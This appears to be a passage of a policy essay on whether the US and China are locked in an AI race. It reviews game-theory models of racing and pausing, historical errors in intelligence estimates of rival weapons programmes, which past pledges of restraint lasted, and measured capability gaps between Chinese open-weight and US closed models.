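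*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets more of these numbers vary. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant work. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The other inputs are the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty of the technology, and the harm from losing control, measured in multiples of the benefit of a safe win.

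When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and uncertainty is low, the paper's formulas imply that a state should pause if its rival is pausing and the cost of losing control exceeds about 1.6. If its rival is racing, it should pause only if the cost exceeds about 8.9. Between those figures, a state should do what its rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this region Trust. Both states race below it and pause above it.

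The results change when one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's capability. The leader should now pause whatever its rival does once the cost exceeds about 1.4, because it would still win about 62 per cent of the time against a racing rival. The laggard should pause only above about 3.6. Between those two figures, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls Subversion, and the Trust region disappears. In this example, a clear leader that puts the cost above 1.4 can choose to pause without first settling whether the China claim is true.

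That result is weaker than it sounds because a state that "pauses" in the model can still win the race to superintelligence, which makes pausing closer to careful development than to a halt. The model also gives each state a single decision and ends when one of them wins, so it can't represent a follower gaining month by month on a leader that has stopped.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its partners, and it shows little about how great Chinese leaders would judge that harm to be.

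### A rival that never stops

The claim that Chinese labs will build dangerous AI is partly a claim about what kind of rival they are, and economists can model doubts about a rival directly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite point. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, there is also an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither firm gains by changing alone) in which both race forever.

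Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm has some probability of being a "crazy type" that never stops. This closely matches the "regardless" reading of the China claim. A rival might behave the same way without being crazy if it thought the danger was small.

With the paper's illustrative figures, including a disaster rate of 1 per unit of time, its formulas show how much doubt a race requires. If news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, racing is the only equilibrium when each firm thinks the other is more than about 91 per cent likely to be the type that never stops. Between about 83 and 91 per cent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Below about 83 per cent, stopping becomes much more likely. At 50 per cent, two rational firms will both race forever at most about 4 per cent of the time.

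These thresholds are high because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous, and they fall if it seems safer. If the disaster rate drops from 1 to 0.6 and nothing else changes, racing becomes the only equilibrium once the perceived probability that the rival will never stop exceeds about 62 per cent.

More transparency can make a race worse before it makes it better. When firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer because a rational rival will soon follow. But firms also lose less by racing until they confirm that the rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. In one of the paper's examples, faster news first destroys the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels about four times as fast.

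Stopping is permanent in this model, but a real lab can resume work the next day. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat to resume could support earlier stopping, because each firm would have more to lose by continuing. The same threat could also support longer races.

### Hidden progress and public warnings

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses an early formal model of an AI race to show that knowing more about a rival can also be dangerous. In the model, each team has a given level of skill and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

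If everyone knows everyone's skill, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the second team will take any risk to win, so the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. On a scale from 0 to 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If teams think a rival's safe victory is half as good as their own, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4. When teams cannot see one another's skill, they don't know whether cutting safety will put them in front, and the danger in the model is lower.

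The assumption that losing the race is as bad as disaster resembles the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this comparison from a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how much competitors invest in safety when they are unsure of one another's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite both papers for two findings that their own model shares: competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, and restraint is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

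The 2016 model and *Racing to Ruin* seem to disagree about transparency because they deal with different information. In the 2016 model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams learn how close their rivals are, which tells them whether cutting safety could win the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, firms learn whether a rival has stopped. An inspector who confirmed that a lab had stopped without revealing how far it had got would provide only the second kind of information.

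Labs can also hide progress by keeping a model internal. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. Firms that pace themselves advance together at the speed of safety research. Firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they can sustain pacing and will not simply race forever. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are possible.

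In one example in the middle range, two firms that are level each earn 0.40 (in units of their current profit) if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead that slows for a while against a rival that always races gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing at once. A firm that is certain of the China claim would therefore earn slightly less by slowing down, although both firms would do better if both slowed.

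If a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before the rival responds. A long enough delay therefore makes pacing unworkable in the middle range. The longest workable delay depends on the danger. With the profit figures from the same example and a constant disaster rate whenever firms are ahead of safety, pacing remains workable with a delay about four times as long at a rate of 0.8 as at 0.6. At a rate of 1 or more it is workable with any delay, and below 0.5 it is impossible with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could gain by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress. That would help only if rivals believed the evaluators, and Chinese officials trying to judge what an American lab has not released face the same problem.

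*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab has made progress worth speeding up to match. Labs with the most valuable leads lose most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In the paper's main example, 18 per cent of advanced labs with such proof publish it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

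The warnings in that example still reduce the chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points. A larger reward for publishing brings more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after every one, and the chance of an accident rises by about 0.08 points. When Ding's main example includes a confidential channel to defenders, only 8 per cent of public warnings lead the rival to speed up, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

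Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always reduce risk if a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, because the lab would keep quiet if warning didn't lower that chance. But the labs with the most to lose warn less often. Candid warnings from US labs would therefore be weak evidence that the leading lab was equally candid.

### How the China claim can make itself true

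The security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures provoke the other, can make a false belief about a rival come true. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to superintelligence. They remove safety rules and fund a crash programme. Chinese officials, who can't be sure that the American programme is defensive, start one of their own. The Americans then cite the Chinese programme as proof that they were right, although their own programme provoked it.

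The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

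*Against racing to AGI* argues more confidently that racing convinces a rival that mutual restraint is impossible than that it changes the rival's real incentives. The paper also argues that no race to AGI was under way when it was published in July 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. If so, it was too early to call a race inevitable.

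The natural objection is that if Chinese leaders want superintelligence for their own reasons, they will treat American restraint as a chance to get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, on the grounds that no rival is certain to. That does not fully answer the objection, which holds as long as the rival is likely enough to race. In the example with k, a probability of two-thirds was enough, or one-third if losing was worse.

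Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence as an alternative to racing a determined rival. Each country would threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this deserves study but has serious problems. Stronger cyber defences could leave missile strikes as the only credible threat, and a country might strike a data centre by mistake. Better algorithms would also eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary, so sabotage would probably slow progress without ending it.

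Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the danger, arguing in his 2024 essay that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The pause example supports part of his case, since a lab with a six-month lead can usually stop for six months and still finish first. But a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses the time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal. Racing now to slow down later depends on a version of the restraint claim, in which the leader holds back only once it is close to winning.

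A leader could also test whether its rival is a real racer by pausing visibly for less time than its lead and watching what the rival does. That would provide some of the missing evidence from a period of American restraint. The evidence would not be conclusive, since the rival could continue in secret or simply be using the time to catch up. The leader also gives up little in a short pause, so the rival might not believe that it would accept a longer one.

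*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. The organisers reported that races were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. This is weak experimental evidence, because it rests on the organisers' observations and the rules they wrote helped to determine whether racing was advantageous. Players also faced no real consequences if the game ended in catastrophe. Still, the games suggest that people who expect a race will sometimes try to negotiate their way out of it.

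### What the models take as given

None of these models can establish whether China is a determined racer. Each starts with assumed numbers for the danger of the technology, the value of winning or the chance that a rival will never stop, and people dispute those numbers. A model can show that a 60 per cent chance of a determined rival justifies racing under one set of assumptions and restraint under another, but the 60 per cent estimate has to come from outside the model.

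The models in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers favor the China claim on one point: a firm can advance at full speed whether or not anyone is ahead of it, which amounts to setting r at 1. Restraint can still be worthwhile in both, and presumably would be more often if followers slowed down when they had nobody to copy.

The two sides are also alike in these models. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms have the same profits and the same chance of being the type that never stops. Roussel and colleagues let one state have a lead but otherwise give both the same interests. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, though they acknowledge that elections and domestic rivalries may pull a government away from its long-term interest. Anyone who thinks Chinese labs are more determined than American ones has to add that difference to the model and support it with evidence.

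Chinese officials have to make the same estimate about US labs. If they think those labs will never stop, they have the same reason to race that the claim about Chinese labs gives Americans. The rational firms in *Racing to Ruin* are responsible, but they stop only if they think the other firm is likely enough to stop too. A US lab of that kind would therefore keep racing if it were convinced that Chinese labs would continue regardless.

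## How past estimates of rivals and past pledges turned out

The race models take the chance of a determined rival as given, but governments have had to estimate it. American officials had to judge what Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's Iraq were secretly building, and later evidence shows how accurate their judgments were. Governments and scientists have also promised to hold back from dangerous work, and some kept their promises better than others.

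The table applies the five questions to seven well-known estimates.

| Subject of the estimate | Error | Question most at fault | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942–44 | Too high | Do they mean to? | Captured papers and scientists |
| Soviet bombers, mid-1950s | Too high | Do they mean to? | Spy planes |
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1957–61 | Too high | Do they mean to? | Satellites and a spy |
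| Soviet forces and aims, 1976 (Team B) | Too high | Can they, and do they mean to? | Later weapons counts and records |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Too high | Do they mean to? | Inspectors, then searches after the invasion |
| First Soviet atomic test, 1946–49 | Too late | Can they? | Radioactive debris |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Too low | What would hold them to it? | Defectors |

### Rivals that did less than Americans feared

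In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory that worked on the American atomic bomb, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". As Wellerstein explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He was mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival will think and choose as you would. He was right that German scientists understood the possibilities. But at about that time, German officials decided a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either.

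By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. British agents could easily trace the movements of Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, and saw no sign of the industry a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while "definite possibilities" remained. This is worst-case reasoning, or planning for the most dangerous possibility that the evidence has not ruled out.

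In November 1944 a team of scientists and soldiers following the Allied armies captured German research papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific leader, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, in a passage the U.S. Army quotes. But Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies seized the remaining materials and scientists in the spring of 1945. One reviewer in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of a book on nuclear spying, also argues that the Americans became confident only after they gained access to the German scientists.

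Groves had reason to assume the worst, because a German bomb could have changed the outcome of the war. But assuming the worst case doesn't show how likely it is, and almost no evidence short of occupying Germany could have satisfied him. The project also continued after the forecast that had justified it proved wrong. Wellerstein notes that Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany was not in the race.

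In the mid-1950s, the US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison heavy bombers. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports that officials later blamed this "bomber gap" on a Soviet deception at an air display in 1955. But the error also came from mirror-imaging. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), analysts presumed that the Soviet Union would build a large intercontinental bomber fleet because the United States had one, although the Soviet Union had little experience of long-range bombing. In July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them.

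The same thing happened with missiles on a larger scale. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the country was mass-producing them. Four months later, a CIA paper repeated his claim as fact. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints an internal CIA history that compares US agencies' February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

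| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were huge and cumbersome, and to concentrate on a better model. American analysts did not know this and treated continued test flights as their strongest evidence of a build-up. But the tests were weak evidence, because a country would also keep testing a missile it planned to replace.

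A few CIA analysts had better evidence. Using information from American missile contractors, they calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of such an effort. The Air Force replied that US intelligence was missing it. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. This was the right thing to estimate, but senators suspected that the administration had changed the measure to hide the danger.

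Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, largely settled the matter. The first fully successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. That September, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. This was still too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 included the true figure.

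The agencies thought they had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBM bases were most likely, and they expected a typical base to have eight launchers. A force of 200 launchers would need about 25 bases. If each base independently had a one-in-two chance of being missed, the chance of missing all 25 would be about one in 30 million. Real bases are not scattered at random, but the calculation shows why a search that finds nothing can rule out a large programme even when its coverage is too limited to rule out a small one.

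The Air Force still dissented, estimating the force at about 50 launchers. It inferred Soviet capability partly from apparent intentions, since one of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial ICBM capability.

Bird and Bird say the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to get more missiles and bombers, forecast about 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. Belfield and Ruhl, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2022), complain that officials sidelined the lower estimates and argue that better intelligence could have delayed the spread of ICBMs. But even the Army and Navy forecast was more than ten times too high, so self-interest explains only part of the error.

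In 1976 the CIA allowed a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge its estimates of the Soviet Union. The panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Its report, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), says the official estimates ignored the possibility that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. But the panel itself overestimated Soviet capability. It forecast perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the number the Soviet Union actually had. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff's later verdict that "virtually all" of the panel's criticisms proved wrong.

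In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had been ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran. Defectors can correct intelligence estimates, but they can also mislead, as an Iraqi source code-named Curveball did when he invented a story about mobile biological laboratories.

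In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis argued that the agencies' conclusion was plausible given how Hussein had behaved, but that they were far too sure of it. They treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, so almost nothing could count against their conclusion. They also remembered that, after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found Iraq's nuclear programme to be much more advanced than they had realised.

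### Rivals that did more than Americans expected

On 24 August 1949, the CIA repeated its view that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union exploded one five days later. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the forecast became more precise but less accurate. In 1946 the agency had expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but by 1948 it favoured the end of that period.

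The analysts were confident mainly because they thought the Soviet Union would struggle to get uranium. Western governments had secured most of the world's known high-grade ore and restricted exports of equipment that might help process it. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had little ore of its own. But it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals, and the analysts had no direct evidence of them.

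The analysts had a good clue but discounted it because it implied more uranium than the surveys allowed. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. Wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures.

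Mirror-imaging also contributed to this underestimate. The analysts based their timetable on the American bomb project and gave too little weight to Soviet spying, German scientists and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. In terms of the pause example, they underestimated how quickly a follower could move when it had a leader to copy. Steury also finds that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

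Gordin found in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Over three months in 1945, Groves suggested it would take the Soviet Union seven to ten years to build an atomic bomb, then five to 20, then 15 to 20. He knew that a trust he controlled held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that the war-damaged Soviet economy could support such an effort. Many physicists guessed five or six years because they respected their Soviet colleagues.

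Gordin thinks the physicists were partly lucky. Uranium and industry did delay the Soviet project most, as Groves expected, but Groves failed to consider that Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Gordin also found that "five years" meant different things to different people, from a first test to a usable stockpile, and that some kept giving the same figure as the years passed. Forecasts of when China will reach AGI can go wrong in the same way if nobody says what would count as reaching it.

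American aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive debris. The National Security Archive reports that routine surveillance flights had begun only that spring. The flights could detect a test only after it happened, so they could help correct the forecast but not provide a warning.

Western governments also underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause but had little idea how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme had existed.

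Overestimating a rival can also lead to underestimating it later, and the reverse. The nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the missile gap had created a myth that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He found that the United States had then underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, for much longer than the roughly three years of the supposed gap. Similarly, officials who had missed part of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 had reason to fear repeating that mistake in 2002.

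### How governments judge intentions

Jervis studied these errors decades before the Iraq war. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that people fit new information into what they already believe about a rival. They also tend to see its actions as more centralised and planned than they are. Because they know their own intentions are peaceful, they assume the rival knows it too, so they read its arms programme as a sign of aggression when the rival may be arming out of fear.

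He contrasted two models of conflict. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor who takes restraint for weakness, as Hitler did in the 1930s. In the spiral model, the two sides are caught in a security dilemma and arm out of fear. A build-up fits both models, so we can't tell from it which one applies. For the same reason, we can't use a build-up to tell the "regardless" reading of the China claim from the "in response" reading.

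Soviet officials had the same difficulty with the United States. History News Network describes interviews in which they said they felt insecure even when Moscow had more ICBMs than Washington, because they believed American intentions were aggressive. Officials' recollections of their own motives are not the most reliable evidence, but their account fits the spiral model better than Team B's picture of a government confident it could win.

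*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on 30,000 documents to study how governments form these judgments. It compares British views of Nazi Germany with American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. Political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, such as personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from weapons, which they knew how to count. Yarhi-Milo later expanded this work into a book, *Knowing the Adversary*. She told Debenedetti in an interview for *Q&A* (2016) that a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports.

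Both methods have succeeded and failed. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in 1938 and came away believing he would keep his word. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet aims were changing, while US intelligence agencies, which were still watching Soviet weapons, were slower to accept it. In the AI debate, one person may judge China by its chips and another by a conversation with a Chinese scientist. If Yarhi-Milo is right, they may disagree because they trust different kinds of evidence, even if both have seen all the evidence.

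*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that if the US government ever runs its own AGI project, a separate body should assess foreign progress, so that the builders cannot exaggerate it to justify moving faster. This arrangement would have removed the Air Force's conflict of interest, but it would not have stopped the CIA from trusting the uranium surveys.

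### Which pledges lasted

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons by early November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. No agreement required them to stop. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. American weapons scientists also ran small secret experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, on the view that these did not count as tests.

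The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, after months of secret preparation and days after announcing that it would. Two months later it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but could not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

People who distrust rivals reasonably cite the secret preparation, because the side that prepared first gained several months. But the Soviet Union had also stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Nobody could secretly continue the tests that mattered most, because outsiders can detect large nuclear explosions. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that was less restrictive than the moratorium, banning tests everywhere except underground, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere since.

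Scientists made a different kind of pledge in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten other American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

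Laboratories appear to have kept to the pause. It lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and competing scientists were all supposed to wait. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, did not open until 1976. After the pause, the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding funds. In 1981 it penalised Martin Cline, who had tried gene therapy on patients abroad without the required approval. AI labs have no comparable funder, and their investors generally want them to move faster.

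The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke, had weaker safeguards than either the test ban or the NIH guidelines. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like one that makes vaccines. President Richard Nixon had already renounced these weapons and ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers saw little military need for them in a country that had nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up fairly little. Soviet leaders wanted the weapons more and had little reason to expect to be caught.

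This is the strongest historical support for the "regardless" reading of the China claim, because the United States stopped its programme and the Soviet Union expanded its own. But Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If they sincerely believed that, their programme was partly a response to an American one that no longer existed. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme. But a government that simply wanted the weapons would have refused inspections.

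The pledges that lasted required little sacrifice or were easy for others to check. No leader in these cases gave up something valuable on its own while a rival was catching up. The 1958 moratorium comes closest, but the Soviet Union had stopped testing too. The cases therefore support the idea that US labs will hold back when it means giving up little, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the labs would do so if it meant losing the lead.

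### How much the cases prove

Five of the seven estimates in the table were too high, but the table doesn't show how often estimates of rivals are too high, because people remember these cases for going wrong, and usually because something expensive or frightening followed. Correct estimates attract less attention. American officials announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place in 1964, as Gordin notes. The 1961 estimate that cut the ICBM figures also cited strong evidence for earlier estimates of medium-range missiles, with about 250 to 300 launchers in place. The CIA office that missed Stalin's bomb had correctly judged that he was unlikely to attack the West.

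The list of famous failures could look the same even if analysts had been right nine times in ten. The true rate is hard to calculate because many forecasts are never clearly tested. *On Accuracy*, a declassified essay on national intelligence estimates, gives the example of a judgment that a foreign leader is in serious trouble. If nothing much happens, the judgment may have been wrong, or the trouble may have been real and passed. A forecast of what Chinese labs would do during an American pause would be just as hard to score if the pause never happened.

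AI is also easier to observe than Soviet missiles were. Chinese companies sell AI services and release many models that anyone can run, so outsiders can test some of their capabilities instead of relying on boasts or parades. But public evidence can also cause false alarm, as Hastings-Woodhouse argues it did when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. And in several of the historical cases, the most important facts were private decisions, such as the German choice not to pursue a bomb and the Soviet choice to build few early ICBMs. Testing a released model would not reveal a similar decision about an unreleased one.

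Most of these estimates also concerned what a rival was doing while the United States pressed ahead. The test moratorium and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons come closer to the question in the China claim, because in both cases the United States held back. The Soviet Union observed the moratorium for almost three years, but it expanded its forbidden biological weapons work after Nixon's renunciation. Together the cases show that estimates of rivals can be badly wrong in either direction. They are a reason to be less sure about Chinese labs, but not to raise or lower the probability that those labs will build dangerous AI.

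## What tests of Chinese models show

Most of China's best AI models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. In 2026 the strongest have come from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which makes the GLM models. The best American models are closed, meaning their makers keep the parameters private and sell access. Testers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a proxy for the gap between Chinese and American models. The proxy is imperfect because some American models are also open-weight, but the best of these trail the best Chinese models.

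### How to measure the gap

A capability gap is how long one group of models trails another on some measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated it by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score. The scores came from an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No open model had done better by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. It will keep growing until someone releases a better open model, and then it will shrink. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting to that day instead gives a gap of only 52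 days.

The same gap can also sound larger or smaller in other units. Kimi's 337 was about 8 per cent below the leading closed model's 368. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Neither percentage measures how long a Chinese lab would need to catch up, because that depends on how much work the last few points take.

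Epoch AI, a research group, found a longer gap for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability and found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This is consistent with Raschka's estimate of three months, because Raschka measured general ability and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week after Barry's estimate. On Epoch's index of general ability, open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, so measuring hacking instead of general ability may account for two or three months of the difference.

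But open models sometimes trail by less in hacking than they do overall. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main tester of AI models, found this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking ability as equal to that of one from February 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared both models with earlier closed ones on hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

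| Source | Open model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
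| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. Raschka gives the gap as an exact number of days, but he calculates it from index scores that have a margin of error, and he gives no range for the scores. A small change in Kimi's score could match it with a different American model and move the gap by weeks. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from different results on two kinds of test, not from a margin of error.

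### Tests of hacking ability

AISI's first kind of test had 70 short tasks, each covering a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged in difficulty from ones for a technically minded beginner to ones for someone with ten years' experience, though only eight were that hard. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

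The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far, on average, as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such networks to test on. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble sustaining a long plan.

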